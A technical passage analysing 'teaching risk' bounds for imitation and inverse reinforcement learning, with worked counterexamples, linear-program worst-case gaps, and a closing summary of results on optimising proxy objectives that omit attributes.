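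More data and computation can shrink only the first term. Its ε has to cover both the error in estimating the teacher's feature expectations and the learner's error in matching that estimate. *Learner-aware Teaching* shows that, for shared features, the learner may be off by 2ε if each error is at most ε. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that, for a learner that imitates from features alone, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error can take four times as many. To reduce the second term for a given task, the teacher has to change what the learner perceives.

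The usual guarantees for imitation cover only rewards that the learner considers possible. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a close match limits the loss for every reward in an assumed class. A learner with worldview A assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features it perceives, and h is the part of the true reward outside that class. Theorem 1 extends the guarantee to rewards with such a part, but allows an additional loss of up to ρ times the diameter.

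### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in the teacher's features and that the learner's features are linear in the teacher's. The second condition excludes many ordinary sensors. For example, if the teacher's feature is the distance to an obstacle, the output of a sensor that only detects whether the obstacle is within two metres is not a linear function of that distance. Both conditions hold when every state has its own feature, as in the five-cell world.

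The theorem also assumes that the learner achieves a close match. In the model of Haug and colleagues, a perfect match always exists because the learner may use any policy, including the teacher's own. A perfect match may not be possible for a learner whose actions can depend only on what it perceives, like the driving program that cannot see tail lights, however many demonstrations it receives. For students that copy their teacher's actions, Mammadov and colleagues quote a bound under which a one-step policy mismatch of ε can lower the return by up to 2√2 · R_max · √ε/(1−γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is 283√ε. Two returns can differ by at most 20 in that case, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

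A teaching risk of zero also does not help a learner that is unwilling to match the teacher. In a simulation from *Learner-aware Teaching*, learners knew every feature that the reward depended on, but some also wanted to avoid certain objects placed near the most valuable items. An ordinary teacher, which ignored these preferences, gave demonstrations to all the learners. Averaged over ten random worlds, the learner with no preferences earned 7.99, while the four with preferences earned 0.01 or less. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which allows a large loss when ε is large, even if ρ is zero.

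Finally, the bound applies to a single environment. Teaching risk doesn't depend on how the agent moves between states, but the feature expectations and their diameter do. If a route planner has matched a dispatcher's routes in one city, Theorem 1 gives a guarantee for that city only. It doesn't cover using the inferred preferences to plan in another city, although this kind of transfer is a main reason for learning a reward. For a guarantee there, the planner would need new demonstrations, and the bound would use the new city's diameter.

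### Another use of the term

In much of the literature on machine teaching, which studies how to choose training data for a learner, "teaching risk" has a broader meaning. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses it for any function that measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with the learner's final model. The teacher then looks for training data that keep both this risk and the teaching cost low. Haug and colleagues, who include Singla, used the narrower definition in a paper later that year.

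The general term leaves the choice of function open. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) uses the loss of true reward, ⟨w*, μ_T − μ_L⟩ for an optimal teacher. Haug and colleagues use "teaching risk" for a different quantity, with which they bound this loss.

Research on teaching robots often uses the distance between the learned and the intended parameters instead. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) does so for robots that learn from demonstrated movements. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) do so in *Training People to Reward Robots*, where people score a robot arm's actions, and they use the same letter, ρ, for their risk. Their risk can only be calculated once the robot has learned something, and it has no upper limit. It can also be large when the robot behaves perfectly. Their robot picks the action with the highest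 estimated value, so doubling all the parameters of that estimate would leave its behaviour unchanged but move the parameters far from the target. Brown and Niekum similarly avoided measuring distance between reward weights because infinitely many rewards explain the same optimal policy.

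## Whether the best behaviour looks best to the learner

A learner with worldview A can explain demonstrations only by rewards of the form ⟨w, Aφ(s)⟩. Even if the teacher demonstrates the truly best policy, that policy may not be optimal for any reward of this form. Alongside Theorem 1, Haug and colleagues develop a second meaning of teaching risk, as a limit on how far the best policy can fall short of optimal as the learner judges it.

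Haug and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind in their Proposition 1. If ρ(A; w*) > 0, a policy that is optimal for the true reward is suboptimal for every reward ⟨w, Aφ(s)⟩. The proposition has to exclude w = 0, because every policy is optimal under a zero reward. It also relies on an assumption they call technical, that the set of feature expectations μ(Π) is a solid body with a smooth boundary, like a ball.

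### The proof on a smooth set

Suppose a boat makes a single trip of up to one kilometre in any direction. The two features are how far east and how far north the boat ends up, so the feature expectations fill a disc of radius 1. The true reward weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the learner perceives only the distance east. The teaching risk is 0.6, and the best trip ends at (0.8, 0.6), on the rim of the disc.

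The proof has three steps:

1. The feature expectations μ* of an optimal policy lie on the boundary of the set, and w* is at right angles to the boundary there. The directions tangent to the boundary are therefore exactly those that leave the reward unchanged.
2. If ρ > 0, some invisible change v affects the reward, so v is not tangent. Either v or −v lowers the reward and points into the set, and a short step that way ends in the interior.
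3. The learner cannot distinguish this interior point from μ*. But from an interior point there is room to move a little in every direction, including the one that raises the learner's reward. Some policy therefore looks better to the learner than the optimal one.

In the boat example, the point (0.8, 0.5) looks the same to the learner as the best trip. The disc also contains (0.85, 0.5), which looks better than the best trip to a learner that values going east, and (0.75, 0.5), which looks better to one that values going west.

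If ρ = 0, the learner can express w*, so the best policy looks optimal. So on a smooth set, the best policy looks optimal for some non-zero reward the learner can express exactly when the teaching risk is zero.

### Finite worlds have corners

The model of Haug and colleagues has finitely many states and actions, which conflicts with the smoothness assumption. Syed, Bowling and Schapire prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) that a finite list of linear constraints describes exactly which discounted visit counts a policy can achieve. The constraints require that no count is negative and that the visits to each state equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues describe the same set in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) as all weighted averages of the visit counts of the finitely many deterministic policies.

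Feature expectations are linear functions of visit counts, so they also form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Proposition 1 assumes that they form a solid body with a smooth boundary, so its assumption fails in every finite world with at least two features. With only one feature, a positive teaching risk means that the learner cannot perceive that feature.

In the gridworlds that Haug and colleagues use for their experiments, the set of feature expectations has no interior. Their features are one-hot, so in each state one feature equals 1 and the rest equal 0. The feature expectations of any policy therefore add up to 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9, which confines them to a hyperplane. The five-cell world adds a second constraint. Every move leads from an odd cell to an even one or back, so every policy makes 5.05 discounted visits to odd cells and 4.95 to even ones, and the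 feature expectations vary in three dimensions instead of five.

Because of this flatness, the proposition must exclude more rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward trivial if all the policies under consideration earn the same return. On a solid set only the zero reward is trivial, but with one-hot features any constant reward is trivial too. In the five-cell world, a reward of 1 in odd cells and 0 in even cells is also trivial. A learner whose only sensor detects odd cells has a teaching risk of 1, yet every policy, including the best one, looks optimal to it.

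Excluding trivial rewards would fix that problem, but not the one caused by corners. Suppose the boat can go only north, east, south or west. The feature expectations of these trips and their mixtures fill a diamond. The best trip is now due east, which earns 0.8, compared with 0.6 for due north. The teaching risk is still 0.6, but a learner that values going east also finds this trip better than any other. Step 2 of the proof fails because no point of the diamond lies directly north or south of its eastern corner.

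Corners do not always help. If the boat can also go north-east, going north-east becomes the best trip, with a reward of 0.99. That trip takes the boat only 0.71 kilometres east, so a learner that values going east prefers to go due east, and one that values going west prefers due west.

### A learner that sees only cell 5

Proposition 1 fails in the five-cell world as well. The counterexample is not in the paper, and the figures for it are a separate calculation. The learner perceives only the rightmost cell, so its worldview is

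A = [0 0 0 0 1]

and its teaching risk is 0.775. The best policy heads straight for cell 5 and returns there every second step, which is as often as the moves allow. Any policy that ever goes left from cell 2, 3 or 4 visits cell 5 less. The best policy is therefore the only one that achieves the maximum of 4.31 discounted visits, and the only optimal policy for a reward of 1 in cell 5, which the learner can express. A learner that matches 4.31 visits must adopt the best policy and earn the full 6.20, although Theorem 1 does not rule out any loss for it.

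To see why a learner can get away with such a poor description of the reward, it helps to list all the rewards that make the best policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised this set for any policy. As Brown and Niekum write it for linear rewards, there is one inequality for each action the policy rejects: taking that action once and then returning to the policy must not earn more. The best policy in the five-cell world rejects going left from cells 4, 3 and 2. If r₁ to r₅ are the rewards of the cells, the inequalities are, in that order,

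r₅ − r₃ ≥ 0

(r₄ − r₂) + 0.9(r₅ − r₃) ≥ 0

(r₃ − r₁) + 0.9(r₄ − r₂) + 0.81(r₅ − r₃) ≥ 0

The left-hand sides are 1, 1.9 and 2.71 under the raw reward weights, and 1, 0.9 and 0.81 under a reward of 1 in cell 5 alone. All six are strictly positive, so the best policy is the only optimal one under either reward.

The rewards that satisfy the inequalities form a wide cone, as is typical at corners. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the polytope of visit counts are exactly the deterministic policies, and every corner of a polytope is the unique optimum for some reward. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies a general theorem to a related polytope: each corner is optimal for a whole cone of directions with non-zero volume. On a smooth boundary, each point is optimal for just one direction.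 The learner in a finite world therefore doesn't have to express w*, because any reward inside the right cone makes the best behaviour look best.

The cone can include weights with large errors. Suppose a learner sees cells 1 and 5 and gives them weights a and 1. The true value of a is −1, but the best policy remains the only optimum for any a below 0.81, even though a positive a gives the worst cell a positive reward. Just above 0.81, the learner's optimal policy is to stay on the left when starting in cell 1 or 2, and the true return drops from 6.20 to 1.33. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the same kind of jump in a world with two states, where the optimal policy switches to a different corner once the angle between the true reward and its substitute passes a threshold.

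The learner's features project the polytope onto fewer dimensions, and a corner may end up inside the projection. With a single feature, the projection is an interval, which has only two ends. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives a two-step example in which deterministic policies produce 2^m different totals of one feature, where m is the number of states the first action can lead to. Only the lowest and highest of these totals can be optimal for a non-trivial reward on that feature.

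The table applies this test to learners with one sensor in the five-cell world. Each total is the discounted sum of the sensor's readings. The best policy looks optimal for some non-trivial reward only if its total is the lowest or the highest possible.

| Sensor readings in cells 1 to 5 | Teaching risk | Lowest total | Highest total | Total of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 4.65 | 0.54 |
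| 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 4.85 | 4.51 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.775 | 0.20 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.447 | −4.11 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.316 | −8.30 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| 1.5, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 9.18 | 9.18 |

The first two learners behave as Proposition 1 predicts, but the other four contradict it. The sensor in the last row gives its strongest reading in the worst cell. Its readings are at right angles to w*, so the teaching risk is as high as it can be, yet only the best policy maximises the sensor's total.

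*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes a teacher that chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability. Such a policy lies inside the polytope, away from the corners. If the degree of randomness is known, two rewards lead to the same policy only when they differ by a trivial reward. No reward for cell 5 alone could then produce the teacher's exact move probabilities in the five-cell world, which is close to what Proposition 1 describes. The framework does not cover teachers that always take the best action.

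### How far the best policy can fall short

Theorem 2 of Haug and colleagues makes a weaker claim than Proposition 1, and it holds with or without corners. For an optimal policy π* and a teaching risk below 1, there is a vector w_L of length one such that

max ⟨w_L, Aμ⟩ − ⟨w_L, Aμ(π*)⟩ ≤ diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1−ρ²)

The maximum is over all achievable feature expectations μ, and ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any vector of length one. The left-hand side is the shortfall of the best policy, which is how much more the learner thinks it could earn than the best policy earns, if its reward weights are w_L. The bound approaches zero as the teaching risk does, provided ‖A‖ stays bounded.

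The proof again splits the true weights into a hidden part h of length ρ and an expressible part e of length √(1−ρ²). Here μ* stands for μ(π*).

1. Since π* is optimal, ⟨w*, μ − μ*⟩ ≤ 0 for every achievable μ. Hence ⟨e, μ − μ*⟩ ≤ −⟨h, μ − μ*⟩.
2. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right-hand side is at most ‖h‖ · ‖μ − μ*‖, which is at most ρ · diam μ(Π). So no policy can beat π* by more than this under the reward weights e.
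3. The next step rewrites e as weights on the learner's own features. The pseudoinverse A⁺ has the property that A⁺A projects any vector onto the row space. Setting u = (A⁺)ᵀw*, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, gives Aᵀu = A⁺Aw* = e. Therefore ⟨e, μ − μ*⟩ = ⟨u, A(μ − μ*)⟩.
4. The vector u may not have length one, so let w_L = u/‖u‖. Since e = Aᵀu, its length is at most ‖A‖ · ‖u‖, which means that ‖u‖ ≥ √(1−ρ²)/‖A‖. Dividing the bound from step 2 by ‖u‖ gives the theorem.

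This argument uses only the optimality of π* and a finite diameter. It does not refer to the boundary of μ(Π), so Theorem 2 holds in the finite worlds where Proposition 1 fails.

The bound can be far higher than the actual shortfall. For the boat that can go in any direction, the learner sees the best trip go 0.8 kilometres east when 1 is possible. The shortfall is 0.2, but the bound is 2 · 0.6/0.8 = 1.5. For the learner that sees only cell 5, the bound is 10.2, although the actual shortfall is zero and visits to that cell vary by only 4.1 between policies.

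A small change to the proof removes the factor √(1−ρ²) from the denominator. Let D be the diameter and t the length of the part of μ − μ* that points along e. If t is positive, the hidden part of the difference can be at most √(D² − t²) long, so the first two steps give

√(1−ρ²) · t ≤ ρ · √(D² − t²)

Squaring and rearranging gives t ≤ ρD, so the shortfall is at most ρ · ‖A‖ · D. This bound is 1.2 for the boat and 6.4 for the learner that sees cell 5.

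The delivery planner shows that this sharper limit can be exact for the reward constructed in the proof. Suppose the van has only two routes, and the second has 4 more discounted visits to fast streets, 2 more to shops and 5 more to schools than the first. With the dispatcher's weights (2/3, 1/3, −2/3), the extra reward is 8/3 + 2/3 − 10/3 = 0, so both routes are optimal. On the map without schools, w_L is proportional to (2, 1), and the second route looks better by 4.47. The distance between the routes is 6.71 and the teaching risk is 2/3, so the sharper limit is also 4.47, while the original theorem's limit is 6.

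### Finding the right reward

When the teaching risk is small, Theorem 2 guarantees that some reward in the learner's features makes the best policy nearly optimal. The theorem's wording allows this reward to be useless. For example, a learner with two copies of the same sensor could give one a weight of 0.71 and the other −0.71. This weight vector has length one, but the reward is always zero, so every policy is optimal. The proof is more informative because it constructs a reward proportional to e, the part of the true reward that the learner can express.

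A learner that somehow knew e could use it safely. If it found an optimal policy for e, with feature expectations μ_L, its true loss would be

⟨w*, μ* − μ_L⟩ = ⟨e, μ* − μ_L⟩ + ⟨h, μ* − μ_L⟩ ≤ 0 + ρ · diam μ(Π)

This is the same limit that Theorem 1 gives for a perfect match.

But Theorem 2 doesn't show that the learner will find e. To search, the learner could score each candidate reward by how suboptimal the demonstrated policy would be under it, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proposes. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the score to teachers whose own loss is known to lie within a given range. For an optimal teacher, the score is the left-hand side of Theorem 2, so a small teaching risk ensures that w_L scores well. But other rewards can score as well or better, including the zero reward, which always gets a perfect score.

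A good score can also mislead a learner whose reward isn't trivial. For the sensor that reads 1 in either end cell, the best policy totals 4.51 out of a possible 4.85, so rewarding that reading explains the demonstrations almost perfectly. A learner that maximises the reading goes to the nearer end and stays near it. From the middle, both ends look equally good to the learner, but its true return is 1.33 if it goes right and −1.33 if it goes left.

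## How far the bound lies from the true worst case

A learner that sees only cell 5 of the five-cell world loses nothing after a demonstration of the best policy, although Theorem 1 allows a loss of up to 6.43. Based on their experiments, Haug and colleagues call the bound overly conservative in general. In a finite world, a linear program computes the exact worst-case gap, which shows where the bound is loose and why. This program is not in their paper, but its parts come from earlier work on imitation.

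### The worst match as a linear program

The search has to cover every policy that matches the demonstration, including randomised ones. Searching over the probabilities of each move is awkward, because changing a move in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) notes that an imitation problem that is non-convex in the policy becomes convex in the visit counts. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The program is

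minimise Σ ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩ · x(s, a)

subject to

(flow) Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a), for every state s′

(sign) x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a

(match) Σ x(s, a) · Aφ(s) = Aμ_T

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Sums without a subscript run over all pairs of states and actions. Each visit to s earns ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩, so the program minimises the true return.

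The flow and sign constraints are the ones that describe which visit counts a policy can achieve. For cell 2 of the five-cell world, the flow equation sets the visits equal to the starting probability plus the discounted arrivals:

x(2, left) + x(2, right) = 0.2 + 0.9 · [x(1, right) + x(3, left)]

Syed and colleagues also show that an agent produces exactly the counts x if it takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). The same formula turns a mixture of policies, such as the one Abbeel and Ng's learner uses, into a single policy with the same return, so the program also covers learners that mix policies.

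The match constraint has one equation for each feature the learner perceives. The teacher's policy satisfies it, so the program always has a solution. Subtracting the program's minimum from the teacher's return gives the worst-case gap.

Syed and colleagues also use the flow and sign constraints, but to find a policy whose smallest advantage over the teacher, across all features, is as large as possible. The closest published program to the one above is in *Learner-aware Teaching*, where the teacher maximises the true return under added limits on what the learner is willing to do. Replacing these limits with the match constraint, and minimising the return instead of maximising it, gives the worst-case gap.

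### The exact gap in the five-cell world

In the five-cell world, the visits to cells 1, 2 and 5 determine the rest. Since the even cells share 4.95 visits, μ₄ = 4.95 − μ₂, and the raw return becomes

R = μ₅ − μ₁ − μ₂ + 2.47

For a learner that sees only cell 1, the return is simple enough to minimise by hand. The best policy visits that cell 0.2 times, the minimum possible, so the learner must never enter it from another cell. The return is lowest when the learner visits cell 2 as often as possible and stays out of cell 5. It can do both by alternating between cells 2 and 3, which earns −2.09 instead of 6.20.

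The table gives the results of separate calculations for this and other learners. All losses are for reward weights of length one, so the raw losses have been divided by 1.58. The last column gives the largest possible gap when the teacher can demonstrate any policy, including a bad one. Calculating it requires a second set of counts for the teacher, but the problem is still a linear program.

| What the learner perceives | Teaching risk | Bound | Gap after the best policy | Largest gap after any demonstration |
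|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.775 | 6.43 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Cell 2 | 0.949 | 7.87 | 2.60 | 2.82 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 8.30 | 7.85 | 7.85 |
| Cell 4 | 0.949 | 7.87 | 2.60 | 2.82 |
| Cell 5 | 0.775 | 6.43 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Cells 1 and 5 | 0.447 | 3.71 | 0 | 2.65 |
| Left-right sensor | 0.316 | 2.62 | 0 | 0.95 |

The learners that see only cell 1 and only cell 5 have the same teaching risk, but after the best demonstration the first can lose 5.25 and the second cannot lose anything. This is because there are many ways to avoid cell 1, the worst cell, but only one way to visit cell 5, the best cell, as often as possible. The learner that sees cell 2 has a higher teaching risk than the one that sees cell 1 but can lose only half as much, so a teacher who preferred the one with the lower risk would choose the wrong learner. The best policy visits cell 2 as rarely as possible, and since the even cells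 share a fixed number of visits, a learner that matches it must visit cell 4 as often as possible. It can only deviate by alternating between cells 4 and 3 instead of 4 and 5.

Part of the slack arises because Theorem 1 has to hold for every demonstration. Suppose the teacher alternates between cells 3 and 4 and never enters cell 5. A learner that sees only cell 5 can match this demonstration with the worst possible policy, the mirror image of the best one, and lose 5.25. The bound of 6.43 is 22% higher than that loss. For the left-right sensor, however, the bound is still nearly three times the largest gap.

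The losses that are zero in the table stay small when the match is imperfect. If the learner's count for cell 5 may be off by 0.1, the match constraint becomes a pair of inequalities, and the program gives a loss of at most 0.21, while Theorem 1 allows up to 6.53. Some tolerance is necessary in practice, because an estimate from a few demonstrations may exceed 4.31, the highest possible number of visits, and then no policy matches it exactly.

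### Adding a constant to every reward

Some of the slack comes from a flaw in teaching risk, which depends on things that make no difference to behaviour. Suppose a learner's only sensor reads 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the five cells, which are the true raw rewards plus 1. Every policy's total on this sensor is its true return plus 10, so the learner can rank all policies correctly. Any policy that matches the teacher's total also earns exactly the teacher's return, whatever the demonstration. Yet the learner's teaching risk is 0.816, because the sensor's readings do not point in the direction of w*.

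The same happens if the sensor stays fixed and the teacher adds the constant. A learner that sees only cell 5 has a teaching risk of 0.775 under the original rewards. Adding 1 to every reward gives the raw weights (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2), whose squares sum to 7.5. The four hidden cells account for 3.5 of this, so the risk is √(3.5/7.5) = 0.683. Subtracting 1 instead gives (−2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0). The visible cell now has weight zero, so the risk is 1.

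| Added to every reward | Teaching risk | Bound on the loss, in raw reward | Actual worst-case gap after the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 10.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 15.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 22.7 | 0 |

Adding 1 lowers the teaching risk but loosens the bound, because the raw weight vector becomes longer and each unit of normalised loss corresponds to more raw reward. No two policies in this world differ by more than 12.4 in raw return, so after either change the bound is too loose to rule out any policy.

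Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of policies. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The second, which applies when the reward depends on the next state, is shifting reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward. The third is adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is constant, this changes every reward by the same amount. The first kind of change does not affect teaching risk, because w* always has length one, but adding a constant to every reward does.

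They also set two standards for a measure of distance between rewards. The measure is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss, and complete if a large distance means that a large loss is possible for some pair of policies. Teaching risk measures something slightly different, how much of one reward a learner cannot express, but the same standards apply. It is sound when combined with the diameter, but it is not complete, because the sensor that reads the reward plus 1 has a high teaching risk and poses no danger.

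### Changing the units of a feature

Units cause a similar problem, as when the dispatcher records a school as 10 instead of 1. Suppose the reward weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the learner cannot see the second feature. Multiplying that feature's values by ten cuts its weight to 0.08 and lowers the teaching risk from 0.8 to 0.08/√(0.6² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.13.

The larger diameter only partly offsets this drop. Suppose policies can produce any pair of feature totals between 0 and 10. A learner that matches the visible total can then lose at most 0.8 · 10 = 8. In the original units, the diameter is 14.1 and the bound is 11.3. After the change, the second total ranges up to 100, the diameter is 100.5, and the bound is 8.04 in the original reward units. The teaching risk falls by a factor of six, but the bound falls by less than a third. The true worst case is still 8.

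In this example, the larger units improve the guarantee because the hidden feature now accounts for almost the whole diameter. Smaller units would weaken it. With numbers a tenth as large, the risk is 0.997 and the bound is about 80. The theorem holds for each scale, so a teacher can try several scales for the hidden features and keep the tightest bound.

Feature matching was already sensitive to units. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm depends on the features being scaled correctly. The algorithm measures closeness by ordinary distance, so changing the units changes which errors it accepts. Their alternative compares the learner's actions with the expert's and adjusts the reward in steps that don't depend on how the reward is parameterized. When the match is perfect,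 changing the units doesn't affect the learner, but it still changes the teaching risk.

### Counting only differences between policies

The dependence on constants arises because teaching risk covers every hidden change in the feature expectations, including changes that no switch of policy could produce. For the learner that sees only cell 5, the most harmful hidden direction is proportional to (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Its entries sum to −1, so moving along it changes the total number of discounted visits. But with one-hot features that total is 10 for every policy, so the difference between two policies' feature expectations always sums to zero.

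A partial repair is to count only hidden directions that differences between policies can take. The repaired calculation projects the reward weights onto all the directions such differences can take, scales the result to length one, and then finds the most harmful hidden direction among them. Without the rescaling, adding 1 to the rewards would change the repaired risk from 0.707 to 0.408.

With one-hot features, projecting onto the vectors that sum to zero means subtracting the average. The raw weights of the five-cell world already average zero. For the learner that sees only cell 5, the hidden part becomes (−0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0), which is the old hidden part minus its average over the four unseen cells. Its length is 1.118, and dividing by 1.58 gives a repaired risk of 0.707, whatever constant the teacher adds.

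The rules for moving can be used to tighten the bound further. In the five-cell world, they fix the total visits to odd cells and the total visits to even cells, so the difference between two policies' visits must sum to zero over each group. This constraint lowers the repaired risk to 0.632 and the bound to 5.25, which matches the largest gap after any demonstration to two decimals. The original bound was 6.43. For the learner that sees only cell 2, the bound falls only from 7.87 to 7.42, while the true figure is 2.82. It remains loose because the diameter measures the distance between policies that this learner can easily tell apart.

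The original teaching risk is zero only when the learner can express w* itself. If the repair uses every restriction on the differences, the repaired risk is zero exactly when the learner can express some reward that ranks all policies as the true reward does. The repair therefore lowers the risk from 0.816 to 0 for the sensor that reads the reward plus 1.

Earlier work on comparing reward functions uses the same idea. Skalse and Abate prove that projecting a reward onto the subspace parallel to the set of visit counts removes all the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, apart from scale. Once the projected rewards are scaled to the same length, the distance between them is sound and complete. Karwowski and colleagues use the angle between projected rewards in the same way, but their definition projects onto the span of the visit counts, which is one dimension too large.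 The span also contains the direction in which the total number of visits changes, so adding a constant to the reward would still change the angle.

Even after the repair, the risk depends on the units of the features and takes no account of the demonstration. For example, after a demonstration of the best policy, the learner that sees only cell 5 has a repaired risk of 0.632, but its worst-case loss is zero.

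### What teaching risk gains by ignoring the dynamics

Haug and colleagues defend teaching risk by arguing that the teacher needs to know only the kernel of the learner's worldview. The teacher does not need to know how the learner picks a policy, which is an advantage over simulating the learner, since a simulated learner may settle on a different matching policy from the real one. The linear program shares this advantage because it covers every matching policy, regardless of how the learner finds it.

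A better argument for teaching risk is that it takes less computation. It requires one least-squares fit in as many dimensions as there are features. The linear program has an unknown for every state-action pair, and a robot with a camera has far too many states to list. *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (2024) notes that one cannot solve such programs directly in large problems.

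The argument is weak for small worlds. In 2008, Syed and colleagues solved a program of nearly the same form on an ordinary desktop computer. A 24-by-24 grid took between 1.5 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the number of features, and a 256-by-256 grid took about ten minutes. The largest grids that Haug and colleagues use have 20 by 20 cells and four moves, so the program would have 1,600 unknowns and they could have computed the exact gap in seconds.

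Computing the bound also requires the diameter, which can be harder to find than the gap itself. *Computational complexity of inner and outer j-radii of polytopes* distinguishes polytopes given as a list of corners from those given by inequalities. With a list of corners, one can find the diameter by comparing all pairs. But the corners here come from deterministic policies, and a 20-by-20 grid with four moves per cell has up to 4⁴⁰⁰ corners. The flow and sign constraints describe the same set compactly, but no efficient general method is known for finding the diameter of a set described that way.

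An easily computed upper limit avoids the problem. With one-hot features, the feature expectations are non-negative and sum to 1/(1−γ), so those of any two policies are at most √2/(1−γ) apart. At γ = 0.9 that is 14.1, however many features there are, whereas Abbeel and Ng's limit rises from 22.4 for five features to 100 for a hundred. But using the upper limit weakens the guarantee. For the learner that sees only cell 5, the bound becomes 0.775 · 14.1 = 11.0, which is more than any policy in the five-cell world can lose. For the left-right sensor, the bound is 4.5, which still rules out the worst outcomes.

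In exchange, this version of the guarantee holds in every environment with the same features, reward weights and discount factor. The exact worst-case gap can change greatly when the environment changes a little. Suppose a one-way door lets the agent leave cell 5 but not enter it. Every policy now visits cell 5 exactly 0.2 times, so a learner that sees only that cell learns nothing from any demonstration. The best policy alternates between cells 3 and 4, and the worst-case gap rises from 0 to 5.25. The teaching risk is still 0.775, and the original bound of 6.43 still holds.

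Any repair that relies on the rules for moving gives up this robustness. Skalse and Abate construct two rewards that rank all policies identically on a grid where moves sometimes slip sideways. When the moves stop slipping, one reward favours going right and the other favours going left. A hidden difference that is harmless in one environment may therefore matter in another. Subtracting the average weight keeps the robustness, because with one-hot features the visits sum to the same total under any rules for moving.

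Ignoring the dynamics therefore makes the most sense when the teacher doesn't know them or has to prepare a learner for many environments. A company that equips delivery vans for a hundred cities, for example, can use teaching risk to compare sensors before anyone has mapped the streets. In the model of Haug and colleagues, however, the teacher knows both the whole environment and the learner's worldview. Such a teacher has all the inputs for the linear program and has little reason to settle for the bound when the environment is small enough to solve.

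## Other formal results on rewards with missing features

Teaching risk applies to a learner that tries to reproduce demonstrations. Many AI systems instead maximise an objective that someone has written down, which can also leave out features. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which any omission eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad.

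### Maximising an incomplete objective

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and a human's utility U can be any continuous function that rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor b_i below which it cannot fall. The human can act only through a robot, and gives it a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then moves the state until the proxy is as high as the constraints allow.

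Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Because well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. Maximising it gives 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. This is worse than where the site began if its four attributes started at 1, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 16. In their simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

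They prove in Theorem 1 that if the state converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower such an attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and score higher on the proxy.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it is one. The condition concerns the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u to the human, ignoring the floors. This set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u if and only if, for every u, every omitted attribute k and every continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes, every sufficiently low floor b_k leads the robot to a state worth u or less to the human.

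Compactness leads to this result because a continuous function reaches its maximum on a compact set, so one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy value among them. Lowering attribute k from that state frees resources for the proxy. If the floor permits this, some feasible state has a higher proxy value than every state worth at least u, and a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in a state worth less than u.

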